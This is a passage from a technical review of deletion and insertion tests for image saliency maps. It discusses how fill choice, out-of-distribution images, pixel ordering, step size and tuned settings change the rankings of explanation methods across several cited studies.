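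Filling a segment with its own mean colour can hide very little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this fill with six plain colours and a random colour for each segment. The experiment covered more and more segments of an image and measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. The mean colour changed this probability least, and had even less effect when the image was divided into more segments. Small segments are nearly uniform, so their mean colour is close to the original pixels, and for a single-pixel segment it would be identical.

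A larger change in the prediction doesn't prove that a fill hides more, however, because the classifier may be reacting to the fill itself. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images made entirely of fill, testing eight common types. If the fills gave the network no evidence for any class, all classes would get about the same logit. For most of the fills, the network confidently predicted some class. The exclusion curve for a photograph of that class would then end high, regardless of the saliency map.

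Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, recorded the internal activations of a ResNet50 bird classifier for 100 images at various stages of deletion and insertion. They plotted these alongside the activations for 500 unaltered test images using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Images with 40% of their area blacked out already lay well away from the unaltered ones. Blurred images also lay apart from them, though apparently not as far. Because UMAP can distort distances, the plot is stronger evidence that both kinds of image are unusual than that blurring has the milder effect. Gomez and colleagues also suggest a cause that changing the replacement colour would not fix, which is that classifiers learn from pictures that contain an object and both tests remove the object.

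*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tried to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of strange pixels. It ran pixel flipping on VGG-16, replacing pixels with zeros and with noise, and included a random ranking alongside the usual explainers. It concludes that both effects contribute to the fall in the output, so altering isolated pixels can lower the prediction even if the original pixels carried little evidence.

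The choice is even harder in medicine, because the absence of a feature can be a diagnostic sign. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared filling with the image's mean value, the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, and the average value of each pixel across healthy training samples. The last has a clear medical meaning, because it replaces part of a patient's scan with what a healthy scan would typically show. The results still varied with the fill, and the paper found no clear criterion for which results to trust.

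### The reasons for blur and constants in RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues knew that a fill can create false evidence. In their example, an insertion test starts from a plain canvas, and the first pixels to appear happen to form an oval. The classifier may then report a balloon with high probability, perhaps because the pattern inside the oval resembles a printed design, though the original object contributes little to this prediction. Starting from a blurred image makes this less likely, because the restored region blends into its surroundings without a sharp outline.

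For deletion they used a constant colour instead of blur. A good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contains from the surrounding pixels and the coarse detail that remains, so blurring it barely changes the prediction.

The argument about blur is sound, but the balloon problem also applies to deletion. A black oval in a photograph has as sharp an outline as an oval on a black canvas. If it leads the classifier to predict a balloon, the probability of the original class falls and the map gets a better deletion score. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore guarded against false evidence in insertion but accepted more of it in deletion, in exchange for a fill that hides more of the removed content.

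Not all later researchers have followed them. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a highly blurred copy in both tests, replacing 1.8% of the pixels per step on 500 images from datasets of closely related categories. Heavy blur removes more coarse detail than light blur, so this partly addresses the objection. It also gives the two tests the same fill, unlike the original pair. Deletion scores from the two protocols are not comparable, even though they share a name.

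### Eleven fills and more than fifteen explainers

Picard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of fills. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explainers on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and repeated the calculation with different fills. The curves tracked the logit of the class. Their 11 fills were:

- Single colours: zero, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median and a random colour
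- Noise: uniform or normally distributed
- Local fills: the image's own mean colour, pixels shuffled across the whole image, and pixels shuffled within a small area
- Spectral fills: scrambled magnitude or scrambled phase

The spectral fills are based on representing an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Scrambling the phase keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine detail but makes the objects unrecognizable.

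The deletion rankings changed so much with the fill that an explainer near the top under one fill could rank much lower under another, even though the maps and the classifier stayed the same. Someone promoting a new explainer could therefore try several fills and publish the most favorable result, or adopt a customary fill that happens to suit their method.

In a test of 14,000 maps, insertion gave a much more stable ranking across the same 11 fills. On a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 maps, deletion was as unreliable as before, and insertion depended on the fill more than it had on the ResNet50. The stability of insertion therefore depends partly on the network. Picard and colleagues think the transformer's architecture and the altered images used in its training are likely causes of the difference.

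Rankings can exaggerate small effects, since two explainers with nearly equal scores may swap places by chance. With thousands of maps, chance is unlikely to explain the large rank changes in deletion, but it may explain some of the smaller ones. The experiment also leaves out blur, the standard starting point for insertion, so it shows how insertion behaves with other fills but not how the standard version compares.

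### Why stable insertion rankings may mislead

The linear model gives no reason for insertion to depend less on the fill than deletion does. Picard and colleagues looked for an explanation in how unfamiliar the test images are to the network. For each altered image $z$, they measured the distance to the nearest training image:

$$d(z) = \min_i \lVert h(z) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

Here $h$ gives the network's internal activations and $x_i$ is a training image. The method, called Deep-kNN, measures distance between activations rather than pixels, so it tests what is unusual for this particular network. With one neighbour, it becomes a nearest-neighbour distance.

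They then marked the part of each curve that contributes 80% of its area and checked the distances there. For insertion, that part consisted mostly of out-of-distribution images, while for deletion it covered fewer steps, close to the intact photograph. They concluded that insertion mainly reflects how a network treats unfamiliar images, but that deletion could be reliable with a good enough fill.

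This also suggests why the insertion rankings were stable. The test starts with an image made entirely of fill, which is very different from anything in the training data. The explainers that score best make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps. If mostly the same explainers do this with every fill, the ranking will hardly change. The ranking could then be consistent even if it doesn't measure which regions the network relied on for the intact photograph.

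The 80% figure is less informative than it sounds. Distance increases gradually, so the share of the score that counts as out-of-distribution depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. And most of the contrast between insertion and deletion follows from the shape of the curves. A deletion curve starts at its highest point, so its area is concentrated in the early steps, where little has changed, while an insertion curve starts low and gains its area later.

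The area that all explainers share can't affect their ranking. Suppose one map has the deletion curve 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 and another has 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0. The trapezoid rule gives scores of 0.25 and 0.50. The intact image contributes 0.125 to each score, which is half of the first map's total, so the entire difference of 0.25 comes from partly hidden images. Even if most of the deletion area comes from familiar images, the ranking of explainers may still depend on unfamiliar ones.

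### Removing information without creating strange images

According to Picard and colleagues, a good fill must remove the information in a region and keep the image familiar to the network. They measured removal by how low the logits fell as the fill spread across the image, and familiarity by the nearest-neighbour distance. None of the existing fills did well on both. Those that lowered the logits most also pushed the images furthest from the training data.

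The two measurements are not fully independent. A network may produce low logits because the evidence is gone or because the image is so unusual that none of its learned features respond. Some of the apparent trade-off could come from counting the second case as successful removal.

Whether a fill is neutral also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues replaced random regions of images with the dataset's mean colour and tested two ResNet50s with the same architecture but different training. The standard one quickly lost confidence in the original class. The other, whose training included many altered images, still predicted the correct class confidently when much of the picture was missing, apparently because it had learned to ignore plain patches. How blank a fill looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether it is neutral for a network.

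Picard and colleagues therefore generate a separate fill for each network. Their starting point is the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the final calculation of the logits. If all of these activations are zero, only the fixed constants in the last layer remain, and no feature of the image contributes to any class. They search for an image that comes as close to this as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

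In this formula, $f_\ell$ is the network up to the penultimate layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of waves back into an image. The magnitudes $r$ stay fixed at their average over the dataset, and the search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. Fixing the magnitudes gives the fill the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an ordinary photograph. The search does not use the image being explained, so the fill can't contain hints about its content.

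The resulting pictures looked very different for nine ImageNet networks. The new fill lowered the logits more than the existing fills did, while staying closer to the training data.

That success is partly guaranteed, because both measurements favour a fill optimised to produce zero activations. An image with zero activations has logits near their constant values by definition, and, as Picard and colleagues note, its distance from the training data can't exceed the size of the smallest activation vector of any training image. But the guarantee applies only to an image made entirely of fill. An exclusion test puts patches of fill next to real pixels, and a network that gives zero activations for the whole fill may respond strongly to the border between a patch and a dog's ear.

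The search can also settle on an imperfect solution, so two runs may give different fills. Picard and colleagues point out that no single image could be empty for every network, so each classifier needs its own fill. An evaluator comparing two classifiers would then change both the network and the fill. A better trade-off also doesn't by itself show that using the fill ranks explainers more accurately. Testing that would require maps of known quality.

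### Inpainting and the husky in the snow

Inpainting seems to avoid the problem by filling the gap with content that fits the rest of the image. Simple versions extend the surrounding colours inwards. More complex versions use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. Samek and colleagues used a simple version in their 2020 review to avoid adding visible artefacts.

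Blücher and colleagues give the theoretical case for it. If $Z$ stands for the replacement pixels and $q$ for the distribution they come from, the output for a visible set $S$ is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim q}\big[f_c(x_S, Z)\big]$$

An ideal inpainter draws $Z$ from all the contents that could plausibly accompany the visible pixels. The average prediction over these draws is the same one that an ideal evaluation model would learn. A fill that ignores the visible pixels breaks the connection between the visible and filled regions, which makes the images less realistic but, as Blücher and colleagues acknowledge, allows a causal interpretation.

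They also have experimental support. Of the five fills they tried, the diffusion model best preserved the original prediction when random regions were missing. Its effect was close to that of leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input, which is possible because a transformer can process an incomplete set of patches. The network's internal activations were also similar in the two cases. Confidence fell steeply when the missing regions were filled with patches from other training photographs, which look natural on their own but conflict with the rest of the picture.

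Picard and colleagues object to inpainting the removed pixels, using the example of a husky in the snow. Suppose a classifier recognises the husky only by its snowy background. A correct map ranks the snow first, so an exclusion test removes the snow first. The inpainter fills the gap based on the husky and the remaining snow, so it paints the snow back, whereas plain grey would at least have removed it. The prediction stays high, and the correct map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly ranks the dog first scores no worse, because the inpainter replaces the dog with more snow.

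They also show two very different rankings for one image, one of scattered random pixels and one with a clear structure. The inpainter rebuilds nearly the same scene from both, so the deletion scores are the same. In that case the test measures the inpainter's skill more than the map's quality.

In the husky example, inpainting measures how much information the snowy region adds about the classifier's prediction, given the rest of the picture. If the rest already implies snow, the region adds little. Testing whether the classifier depends on snow requires images of the husky on grass or sand, which a realistic inpainter will rarely produce from a snowy photograph. Picard and colleagues leave open the possibility that better inpainters could become trustworthy, but more realism alone would not solve this problem.

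Inpainting doesn't prevent misleading drops either. In the review by Samek and colleagues, Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest early drop and then stalled. They connect this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them, and report that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

### Pairing the two removal orders

If every fill has drawbacks, an evaluator might look for a score that depends less on the fill. Blücher and colleagues tested this idea on 100 random ImageNet photographs. They combined five fills, four region sizes and two ResNet50s into 40 set-ups. The fills were the mean colour, patches from training images, a colour sampled from the image itself, simple inpainting and diffusion. In each set-up they ranked LRP, Integrated Gradients, the absolute gradient, a few variants and a random order.

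Exclusion produced 17 different rankings and inclusion produced 23. Three explainers are enough to show the pattern:

| Place | Training patches, exclusion | Training patches, inclusion | Diffusion, exclusion | Diffusion, inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

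The area for a random ranking explains much of this. With a fill that preserves the prediction well, such as diffusion, that area might be 0.8. A map can then improve on a random ranking by up to 0.8 on exclusion but only 0.2 on inclusion, so exclusion separates the explainers better. With training patches, the area is small and inclusion separates them better. The explainers rank in the same order in the two table columns with more room for differences, diffusion with exclusion and training patches with inclusion. Across the 40 set-ups, the gaps between explainers grew with the random area for exclusion (correlation 0.88) and shrank with it for inclusion (−0.92).

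Subtracting the exclusion area from the inclusion area gives the symmetric relevance gain, which always has the same total room for scores to vary. Using this difference reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring explainers low in the list. Scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the standard deviation was about 0.10 on exclusion and 0.11 on inclusion, but 0.02 on the difference.

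A high random area may mean that the altered images remain familiar to the classifier or that the evidence was never removed, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which. Blücher and colleagues treat it as a sign that a fill is reliable, because the classifier evidently still works on the altered images. But a faulty fill that put the original pixels back would get the highest possible value, since nothing would change. The husky's inpainter comes close to doing that.

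The team also measured how much an explainer gains from using the same fill as the test. When the test used 25 regions and simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 with that inpainting and 0.40 with the mean colour. LRP, the best explainer that doesn't depend on a fill, scored 0.35, so Shapley values beat it even with the mean colour. But when the test filled regions with colours sampled from the image, Shapley values based on training patches scored very slightly higher than those based on sampled colours.

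When Picard and colleagues repeated the pairing with 12 explainers and 10 fills, the ranking still changed with the fill, about as much as it did for deletion or insertion alone. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier experiment to its choice of fills, none of which, in their view, removed a lot of information. The number of explainers probably also contributed, because there are more near-ties among 12 methods than among seven, and methods that nearly tie can easily swap places.

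The linear model supports Picard and colleagues on the main point, since changing the fill in the two-region example also reverses the ranking by the difference between the two areas. Subtraction removes the random area, and with it one of the fill's effects on the score, but the fill still changes each region's contribution. The symmetric relevance gain is still a better summary than either area alone, but a ranking that holds under five fills may not hold under a sixth.

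### Repeating the test with another fill

Some recent work addresses the problem by repeating the test with different fills. Schinagl and colleagues report an average over three fills, which makes it harder for a method to lead because of one favourable fill. The average can hide a change in ranking between fills, so the separate results in their supplement are more useful for judging how robust a lead is. Trędowicz and colleagues used mean colour for their main inclusion tests and ROAD as a second fill.

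Kakati and Puhan settled their procedure in advance. They tuned the explainers on 1,000 images, chose mean colour as the main fill, and scored the final maps on another 1,000 images. They then repeated the test with a Gaussian blur, leaving the maps unchanged. The table shows the 95% intervals for MambaLIFT's lead over its closest rival, MambaLRP, in logits:

| Fill | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
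| Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Blur | 0.00 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

Both explainers score around 4 on this scale, so even the larger lead is modest, and under blur it nearly disappears. Kakati and Puhan decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.10 as unimportant. By that standard, MambaLIFT is no worse than its rival on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one. They also chose both explainers' settings using the mean-colour test and tried more combinations for MambaLIFT, which may have contributed to its lead under that fill.

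Kakati and Puhan's results for Integrated Gradients complicate the rule that an explainer's reference should match the fill. With mean colour as both reference and fill, the method scored 0.42 on VMamba-T. When averaged over four noise references, it scored 2.54, even though the fill was still mean colour. The rule comes from linear models and signed values, whereas Kakati and Puhan rank pixels by absolute value in a highly non-linear network. Averaging over several references may also have made the maps less erratic.

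A second fill can change much more than the size of a lead. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested classifiers that find defect patterns on silicon wafers. A wafer map is a grid showing the state of each chip, and zero is the normal value for the background. This makes zero a natural fill, and the audit used it for the main test before switching to blur on 198 maps. Each classifier had its own explainer:

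| Classifier and explainer | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention module, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

When the fill changed from zeros to blur, ViT-Tiny fell from a clear first place to third, almost level with last. All four scores rose under blur, which would happen if the blurred defect pattern were still recognisable. But ViT-Tiny's score rose more than six times as much as ResNet18's, and we can't tell from the two scores whether its map had located the defect or its classifier was more sensitive to zeros. The audit recommends reporting the fill as part of the protocol. For a result like this one, readers would also need the scores under both fills.

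## Experiments that change the order and size of the regions

With the fill fixed, an evaluator still has to choose how to turn a map's values into an order, how large each region is, how many regions to change per step, and when to stop. These choices can change which explainer scores best.

### From values to a ranking

Ranking by absolute value instead of signed value can worsen both scores. Some comparisons don't use the same rule for every explainer. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which proposes an explainer based on generative models, sorts pixels by magnitude for some methods and by signed value for others, depending on the kind of output each produces. This follows each method's conventions, but part of the gap between two methods could come from the sorting rule. Scoring every map both ways would show how much the rule affects the gap.

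Scores can also depend on the arbitrary order of tied pixels. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so large parts of a photograph can share the lowest rank. An explainer that scores a 7 by 7 grid gives the same value to all 1,024 pixels in each square, unless it smooths the map afterwards. Papers rarely report how tied pixels were ordered. If a map has one value everywhere, a program that breaks ties by position removes the image from top to bottom, while one that breaks them at random removes scattered pixels, so the same map can get two quite different scores. Changing all tied pixels in one step avoids the problem.

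An evaluator who combines pixels into squares can rank the squares by their summed values, or rank the pixels first and then sum the ranks in each square. Suppose one square has the pixel values 10, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 2, 2, 2 and 2. Summing the values puts the first square ahead by 10 to 8. Ranking the eight pixels from 8 points (highest) to 1 point (lowest) and summing the points puts the second square ahead by 22 to 14. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which uses saliency maps to detect classifiers that rely on misleading cues, compared the two procedures and found ranking first more informative. The comparison was for a test of whole datasets, so the finding may not hold for Inclusion and Exclusion AUC.

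Because superpixels differ in size, ranking them by total saliency can give a different order from ranking them by mean saliency. A superpixel of 300 pixels with a mean of 0.2 has a total of 60, so it ranks above one of 100 pixels with a mean of 0.5 and a total of 50 if the total is used, and below it if the mean is used. Ranking by the total favours large superpixels. If the horizontal axis counts superpixels instead of area, a map that ranks the large ones first may get a better exclusion score only because each early step removes more of the image.

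Blücher and colleagues measured how much the fill and the number and shape of superpixels change the area under the curve for a random order. The interquartile range was 0.188 across fills, 0.074 across numbers of superpixels from 10 to 500, and 0.037 across superpixel shapes. Region size therefore mattered less than the fill but more than shape. A change in the random-order area doesn't necessarily change how the explainers rank, but it makes comparisons of scores between papers that use different regions unreliable. *EvalAttAI* (2023) partly corrects for this by also scoring a map of random noise and normalising each explainer's result against that score.

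### Step size and stopping point

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) masks a 14 by 14 grid in steps of 5%, or about ten squares at a time. Large steps require less computation but hide detail in the early part of the curve, where good maps differ most. Suppose that removing 1% of an image lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.1, where it stays. The trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.105 with steps of 1%, 0.123 with steps of 5% and 0.145 with steps of 10%. A worse map that must remove 9% of the image to produce the same drop also scores 0.145 with steps of 10%. But very small steps can be unreliable, because changing only a few pixels can trigger the erratic responses known from adversarial examples.

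The point at which masking stops determines which part of the ranking affects the score. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) masks at most 15% of the pixels, to limit the influence of out-of-distribution images. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which explains the answers of a model that takes both images and text, reports results at 5%, 15% and 30% instead of the area under the full curve. On one set of captioned photographs, its explainer's lead over the next best method in the deletion test shrank from 5.46% to 4.77% and then 2.57% as more of the image was removed.

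Where the test stops can also change which method scores best. In the pixel-flipping test of Samek and colleagues, the curve for Integrated Gradients dropped quickly at first but soon stalled, so the method would do better with an early stop than with the full curve. Stopping early suits users who look only at the brightest part of a map, but strange responses to the first few pixels can still distort the score.

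### What the order leaves out

Gomez and colleagues showed that these scores ignore changes to a map's values that leave their order the same. They took one map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplied its values by different numbers and applied a softmax to each result. The softmax preserves the order of the values but can concentrate nearly all the importance in a small area. The four resulting maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, yet had identical insertion and deletion scores. A viewer could easily draw different conclusions from them about how much of the bird in the photograph mattered.

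They therefore proposed a measure of focus. After rescaling a map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1,

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{\text{mean value of the map}}$$

For example, a map with the values 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 has a sparsity of 3.9, while one with 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 has a sparsity of 2.0. Sparsity doesn't involve the classifier, so a map tightly focused on the wrong place scores well. Gomez and colleagues intend it only as a supplement to other scores.

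Their other proposal concerns calibration, meaning that a region with twice the value should have twice the effect on the output. Let $s_k$ be the value of the region changed at step $k$, and $c_k$ the output after that step. The deletion correlation (DC) and insertion correlation (IC) are

$$\text{DC} = \operatorname{corr}(s_k,\; c_{k-1} - c_k), \qquad \text{IC} = \operatorname{corr}(s_k,\; c_k - c_{k-1})$$

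(The printed formulas pair each region with the change at the following step, which looks like an indexing slip.) The results for a ResNet50 that identifies bird species include:

| Explainer | Deletion | Insertion | DC | IC | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 |
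| Ablation-CAM | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
| RISE | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 |

RISE has by far the highest deletion correlation but only the fourth-best deletion score, so the two metrics measure different things. The insertion correlations are all close to zero. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the saliency values reflect the effect of revealing a region about as well as random numbers would. They don't regard this as a failure of the explainers, since nobody had designed them to be calibrated.

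The shape of the curves may explain part of the result. With a deletion score near 0.02, the output collapses almost immediately, while the regions being removed have the highest saliency values. This alone produces a positive correlation, even if the exact values are uninformative. With an insertion score near 0.2, the output stays low for most of the test and rises late, when the values are low, which pushes the correlation towards zero or below. Correlating the same changes in output with an evenly descending list of numbers would show how much the map's own values contribute to the correlation.

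### Scattered and adjoining pixels

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang show that whether the top-ranked pixels are scattered or adjoining can greatly affect the score, independently of what the pixels contain. At the start of their pixel-flipping curves, masking random pixels lowered the score of the true class faster than masking them in Grad-CAM's order. The three best of their six explainers were the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. All three mark isolated pixels, as a random ranking does, while the other three mark adjoining ones.

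This is probably because every masked pixel next to a real one creates an artificial edge, and convolutional networks respond strongly to local edges. Blacking out 9,000 random pixels in a 224 by 224 image creates roughly 30,000 borders between black and real pixels, compared with about 380 for a single square of about the same area.

To separate the effects of layout and content, Wang and Wang designed a control called Reference Pixel Flipping. They took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked $n$ of them at random. If $n = N$, this is the same as ordinary Grad-CAM masking, and if $N$ covers the whole image, it is random masking. Otherwise, the masked pixels lie in the area that Grad-CAM highlights but are more scattered than Grad-CAM's top $n$ pixels. On average, a fraction $n/N$ of them are among that top $n$. They tried values of $N$ from 15,000 to 30,000 and, for each,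 increased $n$ from zero to $N$.

Every version lowered the output faster than both Grad-CAM and random masking. The advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when about half of the reference pixels were masked, and it disappeared as $n$ approached $N$. At the halfway point, only about half of the pixels masked by the control are among Grad-CAM's top $n$, so the control removes content that Grad-CAM ranks as less important. The output still falls faster, which is good evidence that scattering the masked pixels lowers the output by itself. Random masking of the whole image is also scattered but lowers the output less, which suggests that location matters too.

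The evidence about location is weaker because the control also changes the density of the masked pixels. Masking 7,500 of 15,000 reference pixels blacks out half of the highlighted area, while masking 7,500 pixels anywhere in the image blacks out 15% of the pixels in each part of it. Dense noise may be more disruptive wherever it falls. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not vary the area, the isolation and the number of pixels independently. Applying equally dense noise to an area that Grad-CAM ranks low would help settle the question.

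Another remedy is to widen each removed pixel into a small patch, but this increases the area removed. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives an example where the top 1% of pixels in a scattered map grows to 5% of the image with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, 8% with 5 by 5 and 11% with 7 by 7. A compact map grows less because its patches overlap more. The evaluator therefore has to compare maps at the same removed area rather than the same nominal percentage. Using a fixed grid of squares for every explainer keeps the areas equal and prevents single-pixel scatter, but it discards fine detail that a map may have got right.

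The effect of scattering also depends on the fill. ROAD can rebuild most of a picture from scattered pixels, so the same scattered map may do unusually well on exclusion with a black fill and unusually badly with ROAD.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

Layout may also explain why some explainers do well on deletion and others on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced HSIC, an explainer that hides random squares of an image and measures how strongly the output depends on whether each square is visible. It is named after the measure of dependence it uses, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, HSIC beat RISE on deletion but lost to it on insertion for all four networks tested. With ResNet50, HSIC scored 0.105 ± 0.003 on deletion and 0.481 ± 0.011 on insertion, while RISE scored 0.114 ± 0.004 and 0.554 ± 0.010.

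Novello and colleagues attribute this to HSIC's maps being sharper. A map that pinpoints the most important regions scores well on Deletion, because removing those regions makes the output fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image, so a more spread-out map may help by adding useful secondary information. A finer grid gives a sharper map, so they checked their explanation by varying HSIC's grid on another network, MobileNetV2, and averaging the scores over 27 runs. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

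| Squares per side | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.390 | 0.372 | 0.354 | 0.340 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.262 | 0.250 |

Each refinement of the grid improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score, but the insertion score changes much more. An evaluator who used the difference between the two scores would therefore choose the coarsest grid, while one who used deletion alone would choose the finest.

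The scores depend on which pixels rank first and whether they lie together, so "sharp" and "spread out" can't refer to the values in a map here. The four maps of Gomez and colleagues differed in how sharp or spread out their values were, but had identical scores. The grid experiment also changes more than sharpness. HSIC estimates 25 values with the coarsest grid and 100 with the finest, so with the same number of random masks the finer maps are probably noisier. Noise could explain some of the fall in insertion, but not the improvement in deletion.

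The earlier *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) avoids this problem by altering finished maps. It reports that blurring its saliency maps improved their insertion scores and worsened their deletion scores. But the insertion test started from a blurred image while the deletion test filled regions with grey, so the fill may have contributed to the difference. Sharpness also isn't the only factor, since Grad-CAM's smooth maps beat the plain gradient on both deletion (0.11 against 0.19) and insertion (0.64 against 0.51) in the same comparison.

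Novello and colleagues prefer deletion to insertion because, they argue, most of the difference between maps comes from the first few changes. Deletion makes these changes to the real photograph, while insertion makes them to an arbitrary starting image, in their case plain black, which is very far from the photograph being explained. This argument is good for large regions but weaker for single pixels, because an image with a few thousand scattered black pixels can be very unfamiliar to the network even though it is still mostly the original photograph. On EfficientNet, deletion alone would have hidden a weakness of Integrated Gradients, which had the best deletion score of all, 0.078, but an insertion score of only 0.248, against 0.439 for RISE.

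Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar pattern in image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They compared four explainers by tracking the average probability of one class within its object. The explainer that hides grid squares and measures the effect scored best on deletion and worst on insertion. The explainer that produces broad maps from pooled gradients scored best on insertion for both image collections, with average gains of 0.281 and 0.123, compared with 0.097 and 0.031 for the grid method.

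Sakib and colleagues removed or restored the top 20% of the object's pixels in a single step, so these results don't describe a whole curve. The gains also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 0.196 and 0.094 for the broad maps. The team did not measure breadth separately, so the explainers may differ in other ways that affect insertion. The team treats insertion as a complementary check and doesn't use it alone to rank explainers.

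### Choosing settings that favour one explainer

With so many defensible settings, a researcher can search for the ones that give a preferred result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) did this deliberately, comparing LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP on handwritten digits, clothing, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs. It tested 18 combinations of settings on each collection, using three step sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur), and maps with or without normalisation. All of these options are common in published work.

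One version of the search optimized the settings for a single explainer's exclusion score. For LRP on digits, the score improved from 25.20 to 7.86. The size of this improvement is misleading, because scores this far above one suggest that the area isn't divided by the number of steps. If so, doubling the step size would roughly halve the score even if the curve kept the same shape.

The other version looked for settings that helped one explainer relative to its rivals. This is a fairer demonstration, because all three explainers share the same settings in each comparison. On the chest X-rays, any of them could win:

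| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Lower is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable. LRP falls from first place to last by a clear margin. The gradient and KernelSHAP are so close in the last two rows that their order could be due to chance, since the test used 500 images and the table gives no margins of error. On ImageNet, the gradient always stayed in first place, though the search narrowed its lead over KernelSHAP to 74.21 against 74.66.

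Normalisation alone should not have affected these results. Subtracting a constant from a map and dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the regions, so it does not change the curve. Normalisation can change the curve only when combined with another step, such as taking absolute values after subtracting the mean.

As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the $M$ explainers under every setting in an agreed set $A$, from 0 for the best to $M-1$ for the worst, and averages:

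$$\text{MRR}(e) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\text{rank}_a(e)}{M}$$

Averaged over all four collections, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. LRP and KernelSHAP are too close to separate, given their standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31. On ImageNet, the gradient had the worst average rank, 0.41, although it ranked first under the standard settings and under all three sets of settings that the search selected. It must have done badly under many of the other settings, which the individual comparisons don't show.

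The average rank is harder to manipulate than a single score, but someone still has to choose the settings in $A$. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a poor choice could make manipulation easier by adding more options. They also recommend reporting each image collection separately and storing results in a shared open database. Each added setting or explainer requires more computation, and adding an explainer can change the ranks of the others. Ranks also don't show how far one explainer is ahead of another, and the average weights a fill that barely hides anything the same as a good one. Publishing the full table of scores alongside the average would let readers check for both problems.

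## Experiments that train a model on masked images

Most of the tests so far use a classifier trained only on intact photographs. When pixels are removed, its accuracy may fall because the image has lost information or because the image is unlike the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compared these two effects by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. By this measure, missing information accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points lost.

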